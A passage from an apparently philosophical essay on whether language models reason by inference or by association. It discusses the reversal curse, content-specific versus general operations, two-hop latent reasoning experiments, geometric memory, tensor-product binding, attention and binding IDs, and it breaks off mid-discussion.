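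| What the user asks the model to imagine | Answer if the model repeats the city it has just read | Answer if it follows what the sentence means |
|---|---|---|
| Texas moved its capital to Houston. | Houston | Houston |
| Texas did not move its capital to Houston. | Houston | Austin |
| It is false that Texas did not move its capital to Houston. | Houston | Houston |
| Texas moved its largest museum to Houston. | Houston | Austin |

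Psychologists have used double negation in much the same way to test whether people's implicit attitudes respond to logic. Varying how trustworthy a claim is can serve as another test. A system that weighs evidence should change its answer more readily in response to an official announcement than to a rumour, though both put the same words side by side. If the user states the move as a fact instead of asking the model to imagine it, the model might reasonably disbelieve it, so a failure to override isn't always a failure to respond to reasons.

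The leading chatbots have little trouble with sentences this simple. If a model gets them right across many topics and wordings, a critic can still call the process association, but only by giving up the claim that associations don't respond to reasons. Calling the process association would then no longer distinguish it from inference. If the model gets only the first and third rows right, as it would by repeating the city it has just read, the critic's explanation is better.

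A test that required the old link to have no effect would be too demanding. People who read "ants are bugs" briefly activate the idea of a hidden microphone, even though the sentence rules out that meaning. Similarly, "Dallas" might still push a model somewhat towards "Austin" even when the model correctly answers "Houston". This would show that the model has associations, as people do, but not that it used one to reach its answer.

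### When an inference becomes a habit

Repetition can turn an inference, such as modus ponens, into an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. At first, the person infers that they will eat something yellow tomorrow. After enough evenings, the thought of the banana triggers the thought of something yellow by association. The step may still feel like an inference, and the two thoughts are still logically related, but that relation no longer plays a part in producing the second thought.

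Changing a premise can help distinguish inference from association. If the person learns that tomorrow's banana will be a red variety, they will drop the conclusion at once if they inferred it, but a habit may persist until experience weakens it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a somewhat similar study. People who go through a humiliating initiation often end up liking the group more, although association should make them like it less. The usual explanation is that they reason as follows: they aren't stupid, and only a stupid person would suffer this for a bad group, so the group must be good. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, who may not accept the first premise.

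The Dallas circuit seems to contain both an inferential path through "Texas" and an associative link directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". We would expect such a shortcut if the training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together. The experiment with California showed that the path through the state affected the answer, but the shortcut alone might determine the answer to a more familiar question.

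The distinction between inference and association therefore has to be applied to a particular step on a particular occasion. It makes little sense to apply it to a model or a person as a whole. A chess player who recognises a familiar checkmate without working it out can still work out a new one.

### Symmetry and the reversal of learned facts

If an association is only a tendency of two representations to become active together, each should activate the other equally well. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count this symmetry as a mark of association, at least in ideal conditions.

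Real associations are often lopsided. "Ulterior" brings "motive" to mind faster than "motive" brings "ulterior". Part of the reason may be that "motive" has more links, so its activation spreads more thinly. If a concept divided its activation equally among ten links, each would get a tenth. The order in which people hear the words probably matters too. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that people store "ulterior motive" as a phrase, which its first word calls up more easily than its second. They also cite Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz, who argued in 1962 that the link is symmetric but recall isn't. In a typical experiment, people practise recalling the second word of each pair and only have to recognise the first, so the second comes to mind more easily.

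These explanations may be right, but they make symmetry hard to observe. Some early associationists, including Edward Thorndike, accepted that associations have a direction.

The question came up again in 2023, when Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. For example, a model might learn to describe a fictional person as the composer of a certain opera but be unable to name the person when asked who composed it.

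The model's failure to link the composer and the opera in one direction is awkward for both sides. If it had stored a classical association between them, either should have called up the other. If it had stored a fact and could reason from it, it should also have managed the reverse. The result looks like a one-way link, which many psychologists would still call an association, though not a symmetric one. Berglund and colleagues also noted that models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure concerns how training stores facts, not what a model can infer from a sentence in its prompt.

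Later research traces the problem to word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The failures came mainly from predicting text from left to right, rather than from an inability to learn that one relation is the inverse of another. When the training data presented facts in both orders, models were almost equally accurate in both directions. Diffusion models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, are less affected. But a model trained on the same fact in both orders may just have learned two one-way links, so its success with that fact doesn't show that it inferred anything.

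*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid conclusion. This suggests a better test, which measures sensitivity to structure rather than symmetry. If Anna taught Ben, it follows that Ben learned from Anna, but not that Ben taught Anna. A symmetric association connects the two names just as strongly in both cases. A model that accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second, for people it has only just read about, is responding to the relation and not merely to the pair of names.

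### Marks that a network could pass or fail

A fair test must leave open whether a network's steps are inferential or associative. If Boghossian's condition includes responsibility, it fails this requirement because it excludes every machine in advance. The extinction test, applied to weights, would classify every trained link as associative. By contrast, a critic who required associative links to be symmetric would have to agree that a transformer contains no associations, because activity in it runs in only one direction. Much the same would be true of the brain, since a typical synapse also carries signals one way.

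Sensitivity to logical form and responsiveness to evidence are better criteria, if researchers test for them by checking what changes a system's conclusions. A network can pass or fail such a test whether or not it stores sentences in a form Fodor would recognise. Simple networks do fail, including the one that links snow directly to closed shops. Because a network could also pass by learning particular word patterns, such as "did not move", researchers have to vary the contents widely, preferably using contents that are new to the model.

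Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a person can have a rule of logic built in and still follow it only a small part of the time, because other processes interfere. This is plausible for people, who reason badly when they are tired or distracted. But a defender of language models could use the same excuse for every error a model makes, and then nothing would count as evidence that the rule is missing. The defender should therefore say which process is interfering and show that the errors go away without it. This is sometimes possible in a language model. If researchers suspect that a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is overriding a correct inference, they can suppress the link and see whether the right answer appears.

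## Stored links and general operations

Someone who thinks "Fido is a dog" and then "Fido barks" may simply have learned a link between dogs and barking, which would not help them draw conclusions about parrots. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, uses this limitation to define an association as a content-specific transition, a step that works only for the contents the system learned it for. A rule is a general operation, which the system carries out in the same way whatever the contents are. If inference consists in applying rules, researchers can distinguish it from association by testing how far a step extends beyond the cases it was learned from.

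### Why a step gives the right result

A good step in a computation is, in Shea's phrase, faithful to content, meaning that if its inputs are true, its output is true or at least likely to be. The distinction between stored links and general operations depends on why the step is faithful. A trained image classifier that outputs "train" for certain pictures is usually right, but only because those pictures tend to show trains and that output stands for trains. By contrast, a system that gets from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" can take the same step from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish" without having learned anything about meerkats.

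Shea's main example of content-specific computation is a basic deep network, which learns to give the right output for each of a large set of inputs. Knowing which pictures should produce "train" tells us almost nothing about which should produce "cherry", so training has to fit both, using the same weights. This is why such networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new ruins what they learned before. Shea treats it as an empirical question whether the steps between layers are content-specific too. A 2015 analysis of one image network suggested that they often are, with different arrangements of edges leading to different shapes.

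The contrasting example is episodic reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, such as winning a video game. The episodic version also keeps a record of every situation it has encountered and the reward that followed. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar ones in the record and averages their rewards, giving more weight to closer matches:

estimated value of an action = Σ (similarity × reward) / Σ similarity

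Suppose the system took a certain action in three earlier situations, whose similarities to the new one are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and received rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The estimated reward is (0.8 + 0 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.6. The calculation is the same for any situation and any memory, which makes it a general operation. The system can also use a memory after a single experience, without changing what it has already stored, but it has more to search as its record grows.

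A network needs more than memory to perform general operations. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries information from one moment to the next, but according to Shea it treats that information as one more content-specific input. Shea sees transformers as a mixed case. GPT-3, an early large language model, can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and Shea explains this as a trained response to what is in effect one very long input. But Shea also cites evidence that some parts of transformers perform more general operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence. Networks can learn general operations without designers building them in.

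Content-specific computation requires many more resources when the right response depends on a long history. Gallistel and King call this problem the "infinitude of the possible". If an animal can make any of 10 observations each day, there are a million possible histories over six days, and a system that only maps inputs to outputs would need a separate mapping for each. Similarly, a table of the sums of three digits has 1,000 rows, but a system that can add any two numbers can find any of these sums by adding twice.

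Shea defines association differently from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. They count their fixed routine about rain and wet streets as neither an inference nor an association, but Shea would count it as an association because it is only about rain. Shea's general operations also include more than inferences. Averaging the rewards of similar memories is a general operation, but it isn't deducing a conclusion from premises. So even if every inference is a general operation, finding a general operation in a language model isn't enough to show that the model infers.

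### One hundred sentences and twenty words

Philosophers of language reached a similar distinction by asking what people know when they know a language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes an example by W. V. Quine, in which boys at two Danish schools learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

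In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed a way to tell such cases apart, using a tiny language whose 10 names and 10 predicates form 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One speaker might understand them through 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another might have a state for each name, a state for each predicate and a rule for combining them. Both speakers understand every sentence in the same way, but their abilities have different causes. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that Evans and later Martin Davies looked for evidence of this difference in how speakers acquire, lose and revise their understanding.

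| What happens to the speaker | 100 separate dispositions | 20 shared states and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition or shared state is lost | 1 sentence goes | 10 sentences go |
| The states for "John" and "bald" are both lost | Not applicable | 19 sentences go |
| The rule of combination is lost | Not applicable | All 100 sentences go |
| The speaker learns an eleventh name | 10 new dispositions | 1 new state |
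| A predicate changes its meaning | 10 changes | 1 change |

Wright (1986) describes the general idea as requiring a theory of what speakers understand to match the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie their dispositions.

Davies found a problem with relying on what speakers lose. A speaker could store the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with 10 rows and 10 columns, kept working by two kinds of nutrient. If a supply fails, ten sentences can disappear together, just as if the speaker had lost a word, even though the ten cells share only a supply and there is no state for that word. The test fails, according to Davies, because the causes of the loss have nothing to do with the information in the cells. Revision is a better test, because learning that "bald" now means "tall" should change all ten sentences at once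 only if they depend on a shared state for "bald". The blog post expresses doubt that this solves the problem, since someone might invent an equally misleading mechanism for revision.

The same problem arises when researchers switch off part of a language model and several abilities disappear together. Those abilities may depend on one shared representation, or the damage may have disrupted the model more generally. Replacing one representation with another is more like Davies's revision. When researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas experiment, the model gave the capital of California, which general damage wouldn't explain.

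Evans didn't think the shared states were beliefs. A rat that avoids a food after being poisoned can do little else with what it has learned. A person who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, warn friends, serve it to an enemy or take a little each day to build up immunity. The state for "John" in Evans's language is more like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences. Sharing a state between ten sentences therefore shows less than using one representation to answer many kinds of question. Experiments on Claude have also examined this broader use.

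In the Dallas case, a system that knows 20 cities in each of 50 states could store the state capital separately for each of the 1,000 cities. Or it could store 1,000 links from cities to states and 50 from states to capitals. If a state moved its capital, the first system would need 20 changes and the second only one. But each of the 1,050 links is still content-specific, since the link from Texas to Austin can't be used to find Ohio's capital. Only the way the system combines links could be general, if it can use the result of any lookup to start another, including for facts it has never combined before.

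### The lookup table and the implementation reply

Block's imaginary conversation machine, which finds a prepared reply to anything a judge might type, is the limiting case of content-specific organisation. No two replies depend on a shared state, so deleting one doesn't affect the others. Searching the table is a general operation, but the replies are sensible because people worked them out in advance. The table would also be impossibly large. Covering every string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take 10⁸⁰ rows, about the number of atoms in the observable universe.

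A deep network isn't a lookup table even if each of its steps is content-specific. Shea points out that later layers can reuse what an early layer has computed, as when a network detects an edge once and uses the result to recognise many objects. Evans's second speaker similarly relies on content-specific knowledge of 20 words and a general rule for combining them.

The reply that brains are also made of associative connections does not remove this difference. Evans's two speakers both have brains made of neurons, and an engineer could build either speaker from the same threshold units. They differ in which states cause which, so they would lose and revise different sentences. Pointing out that people also have neurons therefore does not answer a critic who says that a language model stores its answers one by one.

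The same point limits what the critic can say about weights. Shea notes that at the level of single units, every deep network performs the same general operation, a weighted sum, on all its inputs. The network also usually runs on an ordinary computer, which performs many general operations. Shea's claim that deep networks compute in a content-specific way therefore applies only to patterns of activity that represent something. Whether a model's steps are content-specific at that level depends on how it behaves with new facts and on what happens inside it.

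### Combining invented facts

Questions about real places are a poor test, because a model may have seen the whole answer in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In one case, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city named Showing. They then ask the model where Russ's spouse was born.

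They created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the question that combines the two facts, answered both with and without written steps. This gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts in general. For the other 243, the models learned each fact separately and saw the combined question only in the test. Each question was phrased in 30 ways, to help the models learn the facts and not just particular wordings.

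Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the separate facts and mostly answered the combined questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four models performed at chance. Llama and Qwen gave the right city no more probability than a random answer from the test.

Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama. The first addressed the order in which a transformer works through its layers. If a later layer identifies the spouse, the model can't then use a birthplace stored in an earlier one, so they trained the facts about marriages into the first 12 or so layers and those about birthplaces into the next 12. If order had been the only problem, the models should already have answered about half the questions by luck, and this training should have fixed the rest, but it didn't. The second remedy was to train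 the model to represent the spouse internally while it read the question. This worked for the pairs in the training data but didn't carry over to new ones.

The result changed when one fact was real. In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned only invented facts about people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Balesni and colleagues then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by using what it already knew about Scala. They repeated this with 17 sets of facts and 63 types of question:

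| Type of question | Average accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| The invented fact alone | Over 99% |
| The real fact alone | About 65% |
| Both facts combined | About 20% |

If the model had combined the two facts whenever it could give each one separately, it would have scored around 64% on the combined questions. It scored about a third of that, which is still good evidence that it sometimes combined facts that had never appeared together in its training. Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't explain the result. That seems right for programming languages, but less certain for another of their examples, in which the same woman was born in Finland, because the model could have got the country from her Finnish surname, Virtanen.

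In the successful cases, the model had to select the right fact about Scala, because the researchers asked about its creator and about other properties, such as the year the language appeared. A chain of ordinary associations could lead from Nadia to Scala to its creator, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the selection. The failures are even harder to explain this way. If Russ activates Hay, and Hay activates Showing, a simple chain should lead from Russ to Showing, but it didn't.

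Balesni and colleagues also ran a version of the test suggested earlier, in which a model has only just read the facts. When they put both facts in the prompt, along with facts about ten other couples, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions directly without fine-tuning. They suggest this is easier because attention can reach both facts at once. Training on documents that contained both facts also helped, but the model could then have learned a direct link from Russ to the city.

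These models date from 2024, and two of them are small. The results show that a model can know two facts and still fail to combine them without writing out the steps, but they don't set a limit on what later models can do. Balesni and colleagues also tested models released up to April 2025 on real facts, and found that the performance gap between answers with and without written steps might be narrowing as models grow. Because the facts were real, some of that improvement could come from memorisation.

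### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 items and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each item, or 40,000 in all. The networks learned every fact individually. They also learned the answers to 273,600 questions that combine two facts, but these questions used only 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts never appeared in a combination during training, so the researchers could test what happened when these unpractised facts came first, second or in both places.

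Their main network had eight layers. They compared it with a looped version in which the top four layers used the same weights as the bottom four, so information passed through the same four layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reaches 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
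| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

All of these questions were new to the networks. The ordinary network could therefore combine facts it had never seen together, which a table of stored answers couldn't do. But it succeeded only if the second fact had already been the second step in other questions.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to different layers doing different parts of the task. By the fifth layer, the network had identified the middle item, the equivalent of Texas in the Dallas question. To test whether the network had a single representation of each middle item, they took the representation from one fact and inserted it into a question that reached the same item through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly after the swap, and this change came at about the same time as it began to answer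 new combinations correctly. The network now represented the middle item with a state shared across facts, much like the states in Evans's second speaker.

The failure occurs in the second step. When a question involves only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict this conversion almost perfectly. In a combined question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, starting from an internal representation of the middle item. They had learned to do this only for facts that appeared in combinations during training, so the network in effect needed a second copy of each fact.

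Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal representations but never combined, and the network became much better at the questions it had been failing. The second, the looped design, solves the problem without this extra training. Both passes use the same weights, so the network can reuse a fact it learned as the answer to a simple question when it needs that fact as a second step. To do this, it also had to represent items in a common format. The similarity between an item in the fifth layer and the same item as an input in the first layer was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one, where 1 means identical in direction.

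The explanation fits Balesni and colleagues' results well. Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace were both new to Llama, so it had no practice using the second fact. Nadia's favourite language was also new, but Llama had probably used its knowledge of Scala in many contexts during its original training. If so, it should be much harder for Llama to combine a real first fact with an invented second one than the reverse. Balesni and colleagues tested only invented first facts, so their conclusion that one natural fact is enough goes further than their evidence.

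It also explains why written steps help so much. When a model writes "Hay", the name comes back as ordinary input at the first layer, where the model can directly use what it learned about Hay. This has much the same effect as a loop. A model may thus be unable to combine two facts in a single pass but able to do so in general when it writes out the steps. A critic who calls its knowledge a set of stored links should say whether they mean the model in a single pass or the model when it writes.

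Small networks trained on artificial facts may differ from large language models, which have many more layers and could store the same fact in several of them. Zhang and colleagues did extend the looped design to facts in ordinary language from Wikidata, a public database, and to an architecture based on Llama. When both facts were unpractised, these versions were between 54% and 66% accurate, far above chance but below the 84% in the main experiment.

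### When many steps become one

A model may correctly answer a question that seems to need several steps without taking those steps. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks can store facts in a way that reduces a long chain of steps to a single comparison (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025).

They distinguish two ways of storing which items belong together. In associative memory, each item has an arbitrary code, and a separate table of weights W records the pairs that occurred together. In geometric memory, the codes themselves contain the information, because related items have similar codes. In the simplest versions, the strength of the connection from item u to item v is:

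- associative memory: code(u) · W · code(v)
- geometric memory: code(u) · code(v)

The first is high only for pairs that appeared in training. The second can also be high for items that never appeared together but are connected through other items.

To test which of these a network uses, Noroozizadeh and colleagues built a map in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central point. A network learned every link between neighbouring points, then had to output the first point on the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With only a table of neighbours, it would have to work back from the endpoint one link at a time, for up to ten links, with no training on the steps in between. The researchers argue that this should be extremely hard to learn, since the number of possible chains grows exponentially with path length.

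Yet transformers learned it. The researchers trained them on the first point of 75% of the paths and tested them on the rest. On maps of up to 50,000 points, accuracy on the unseen paths was far above chance and reached 100% on some maps.

The networks had given points on the same path similar codes. Suppose, for example, that an endpoint has the code (0.9, 0.1), and that the candidates for the first point are (1, 0.1) on its own path and (0.1, 0.9) on another. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for the correct point and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the wrong one. The network can therefore pick the correct point without passing through any of the points in between.

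This arrangement appeared even when the networks learned only the links between neighbours, with no questions about paths. On small maps, the same kinds of network could instead store the links associatively if the researchers kept the codes fixed. Associative storage took about two training steps to learn, compared with around 100 for the geometric arrangement. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can partly explain why a very simple network learns the geometric arrangement instead, but they can't yet explain this for transformers.

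Geometric memory is awkward for both sides of the debate. It contradicts the idea that a network trained on pairs can only store those pairs, since it captures connections that no single example contained. But the network answers with a single similarity comparison, which looks more like Hume's association by resemblance than a chain of reasoning. This comparison is a general operation in Shea's sense, since it is the same for every pair of points. Any inference about how distant points are related happened during training, before anyone asked the question.

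Similarity is also an unreliable guide to facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that geometric memory retrieves facts only approximately and might produce connections that don't exist. Closeness alone doesn't specify how two things are related, so it couldn't distinguish a person's birthplace from their spouse's. So far, the evidence that geometric memory supports this kind of reasoning comes only from artificial tasks. To show that a language model took two steps, a researcher should therefore look for the middle item and change it, as in the Dallas experiment.

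### Content-specific steps in human thinking

People often rely on content-specific steps. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, and an experienced doctor may recognise a common rash at a glance. If using such steps meant that a language model was not reasoning, it would seem to mean that people who use them are not reasoning either.

Shea's view of human concepts helps with this objection. A thinker can use the concept of a dog to go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", without first thinking that dogs bark. The thinker can also use it in "All dogs are mammals, Fido is a dog, so Fido is a mammal", a form of inference that works equally well with any other concept. Shea thinks much of the power of human thought comes from using the same concepts in both ways. Content-specific steps are fast but take a lot of learning. General operations can deal with new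 cases, but the thinker then has a vast number of possible premises to combine and no obvious way to find the relevant ones.

So the doctor, like the chess player who recognises a familiar checkmate, can judge by association and still be capable of inference. The relevant question about a model is whether it can also apply a general operation when no stored link fits the case.

A deeper problem is that the step from dog to barking seems reasonable, and Shea calls it an inference. It tends to lead from truth to truth, and someone who makes it could defend it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would require the extra premise that dogs bark before counting the step as an inference. A critic who uses content-specificity against language models has to agree with them, and accept that people infer less often than they think they do. Someone who prefers Shea's usage can still separate stored links from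 general operations, but can no longer say that content-specific steps are never inferences.

The distinction may also be one of degree. Shea describes some operations in transformers as only "relatively" general. Evans's example also allows for intermediate cases, such as a speaker who has shared states for eight of the names and all ten predicates but has memorised the 20 sentences about the other two people one by one. Even the 81-unit network for modus ponens is general only over propositions with a 20-digit code.

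The difference between stored links and general operations is real even though it is a matter of degree, since researchers can measure how far a step extends to contents it wasn't trained on. But a single score can leave it unclear how a network succeeds or fails. A looped network that combines 54% of unpractised facts might be applying one general operation unreliably, or it might have learned to combine some facts and not others. In the first case, its errors should be scattered across facts and relations; in the second, they should recur on the same ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about networks with strange gaps would apply only to the second case.

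## Variable binding

To apply modus ponens, a system has to track which proposition is the "if" part of a conditional and which is the "then" part, because swapping them turns a valid inference into a fallacy. The 81-unit network does this by holding the two parts in separate rows of units. A bare link between two concepts has no "if" part or "then" part. Philosophers have raised this objection to associationism since Kant, and call it the problem of predication.

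### Linked concepts and complete thoughts

To think that birds fly is to attribute flying to birds, but someone whose concept "birds" reliably activates the concept "fly" may only be having one idea after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty in Jerry Fodor's terms: association is a causal relation between mental representations, whereas predication relates the things those representations are about, and it is hard to see how association could produce predication.

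"Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" contain the same three concepts but have very different consequences for what someone should believe and do. The order in which the concepts become active can't distinguish the two thoughts, because "Max was wronged by Audrey" reverses the order of the first sentence and keeps its meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, a property they called systematicity. A theory of thought should explain both systematicity and how the two thoughts differ.

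Some associationists deny that there is much to explain. Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark wrote in 2002 that concepts mostly don't combine in this way. Others allow richer associations. Rescorla and Pearce both argued that animals can associate a whole combination of stimuli with an outcome. A network could likewise have one unit for "Audrey wronged Max" and another for "Max wronged Audrey". But to cover 100 people, it would need 9,900 units for the verb "wronged" alone, and it could have one unit of a pair without the other.

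The alternative is to represent the parts and how they fit together. In "Audrey wronged Max", the roles are agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted upon), and the fillers are Audrey and Max. Variable binding means temporarily assigning a filler to a role. According to *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a network has to keep information about separate objects from interfering when it represents them together, even in combinations it has never encountered, so the separation can't depend only on what the objects are.

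### Binding by multiplication

In 1990 Paul Smolensky showed how a network can bind with simple arithmetic. Suppose that four patterns of activity over two units stand for the fillers and roles:

- Audrey = (1, 0) and Max = (0, 1)
- agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1)

Adding the fillers gives (1, 1) for both sentences, so addition loses the difference. Adding the roles as well gives (2, 2) for both, which is no better. Smolensky instead multiplied every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result, called an outer product or tensor product, is a grid with a row for each filler unit and a column for each role unit. For "Audrey wronged Max", Audrey times agent gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Max times patient gives one with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of these grids represents the sentence. Multiplying it by the pattern for a role recovers the filler:

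| Sentence | Fillers added | Outer products added (top row; bottom row) | Grid times agent | Grid times patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey wronged Max | (1, 1) | (1, 0); (0, 1) | (1, 0) = Audrey | (0, 1) = Max |
| Max wronged Audrey | (1, 1) | (0, 1); (1, 0) | (0, 1) = Max | (1, 0) = Audrey |

Hebb's learning rule also computes an outer product. It changes the connection between two units by the product of their activities, so pairing the filler units with the role units once, with the learning rate η set to 1, changes their connections by the numbers in the grid. Binding therefore needs only a mechanism that associationists have always accepted. But here the rule links Audrey to the role of agent and Max to the role of patient, whereas classical associationists linked Audrey to Max.

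The scheme is exact only if the patterns for the roles don't overlap. If patient were (0.6, 0.8), then multiplying the grid for "Audrey wronged Max" by agent would give (1, 0.6), which is Audrey with a good deal of Max mixed in. Representing two events at once causes another problem, because the grids for "Audrey wronged Max, and Ben wronged Cleo" add up to the same total as those for "Audrey wronged Cleo, and Ben wronged Max". To tell them apart, the system needs a third pattern that marks which event each filler belongs to. If each pattern has 1,000 numbers, binding a filler to a role takes a million numbers, and multiplying by the event pattern too takes a billion. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reviews later schemes that compress each binding to the length of a single pattern, but recover the filler only approximately.

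### Attention as a temporary memory

Transformers have a part that does something very similar. At each token position, an attention head (one of several units of attention that work in parallel in each layer) computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To update a position, the head compares that position's query q with the key k of every earlier position and of its own, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

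weight of position j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σ (weight of position j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the keys, and v is a value. The key works as an address, and the value is what is stored there. Dhayalkar proposes reading keys as roles and values as fillers, so that each lookup recovers a filler from its role.

The match with Smolensky's scheme is exact if the head uses the raw comparisons q · kⱼ as weights. The output then equals the sum of the outer products of each value with its key, multiplied by the query. The exponential makes the lookup sharper. With the overlapping roles above, the raw comparisons are 1 for agent and 0.6 for patient, which gave a blurred answer. If the model scales them up to 10 and 6, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is almost entirely Audrey.

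These bindings are temporary because the keys and values depend on the current text, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. This is relevant to the objection, based on Gallistel and King's work, that reasoning requires a memory a system can write to and read from as it works. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to memory addressing in a symbolic computer, since information at one position can direct attention to another.

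Dhayalkar's paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, and it lists ways real models may fall short: their keys overlap, one head often serves several functions, and a model might never learn to bind variables even if its architecture allows it.

Attention also helps explain why the Dallas experiment looks so associative. The researchers took the attention pattern as given, so they mapped only what happened after any binding that attention performed. The two sentences about Audrey and Max could produce identical lists of active concepts if the lists left out where each concept was active. A diagram of concepts activating other concepts will therefore tend to look like association whether or not the model binds.

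### Binding in brains

A brain has no obvious counterpart to token positions. One proposal is that it binds by timing. The cells for Audrey would fire in step with the cells for agent, and the cells for Max would fire in step with the cells for patient at other moments. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak built a network model of relational reasoning on this principle in 2003.

Early recordings supported the idea that cells mark which features belong together by firing in synchrony. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex with separate fields of view fired in synchrony when one long bar moved across both fields. The synchrony was weaker when two short bars moved in the same direction, and absent when they moved in opposite directions. Later recordings from monkeys were less favourable. In 2004 Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found that cells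 fired more strongly when they responded to parts of the same curve, but that the synchrony between them did not reflect which parts belonged together.

Such experiments concern the parts of a visible object rather than roles in an event, such as who wronged whom. In 2015, Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene studied roles by scanning people while they read sentences like "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". Activity in part of the left temporal lobe distinguished the two sentences, and neighbouring areas seemed to carry the agent and the patient separately. This would fit a brain that gives each role its own place, as the 81-unit network does. But a scan averages over many cells, so it can't show how they bind. Nobody has established how brains bind, so a defender of language models can't claim that the models do it the same way.

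### Tags that pair people with facts

Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) is one of the first detailed studies of binding in language models. They gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. The researchers paired names and countries at random, so the model can't have stored the answer. It has to combine a pairing from the passage with a fact it learned in training, such as that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

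Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks each pair with an abstract tag, called a binding ID. It adds one pattern of numbers to its activity at "Alice" and a matching one at "France", and uses different patterns for "Bob" and "Thailand". The tags don't depend on the particular people or countries. To test this, they averaged over many passages to estimate the difference between the first pair's tag and the second's. They then swapped the tags inside the model while leaving the names and countries unchanged.

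| Tags swapped | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those on the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random patterns instead | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. If the intervention had just damaged the model, repeating it should have done more damage, but the second swap restored the original pairs. Links between concepts can't explain this pattern, because the concepts stayed the same throughout.

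The model can bind by addition, which failed for Audrey and Max, because each name and country keeps its own token position, so the model never has to add everything into one total. The tags mark which items belong together, as the third pattern does in Smolensky's scheme. Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, and tags from one task also worked in other tasks. In one question-answering task, however, they found that the model used a different method.

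Their main experiments used only two pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion weights. Earlier work had suggested that models find an item by its place in the order, for example by working out that the question is about the second pair. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such ordering information, which doesn't depend on the contents, as a common finding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that this was only part of the story, and designed pairs of texts to separate three possibilities:

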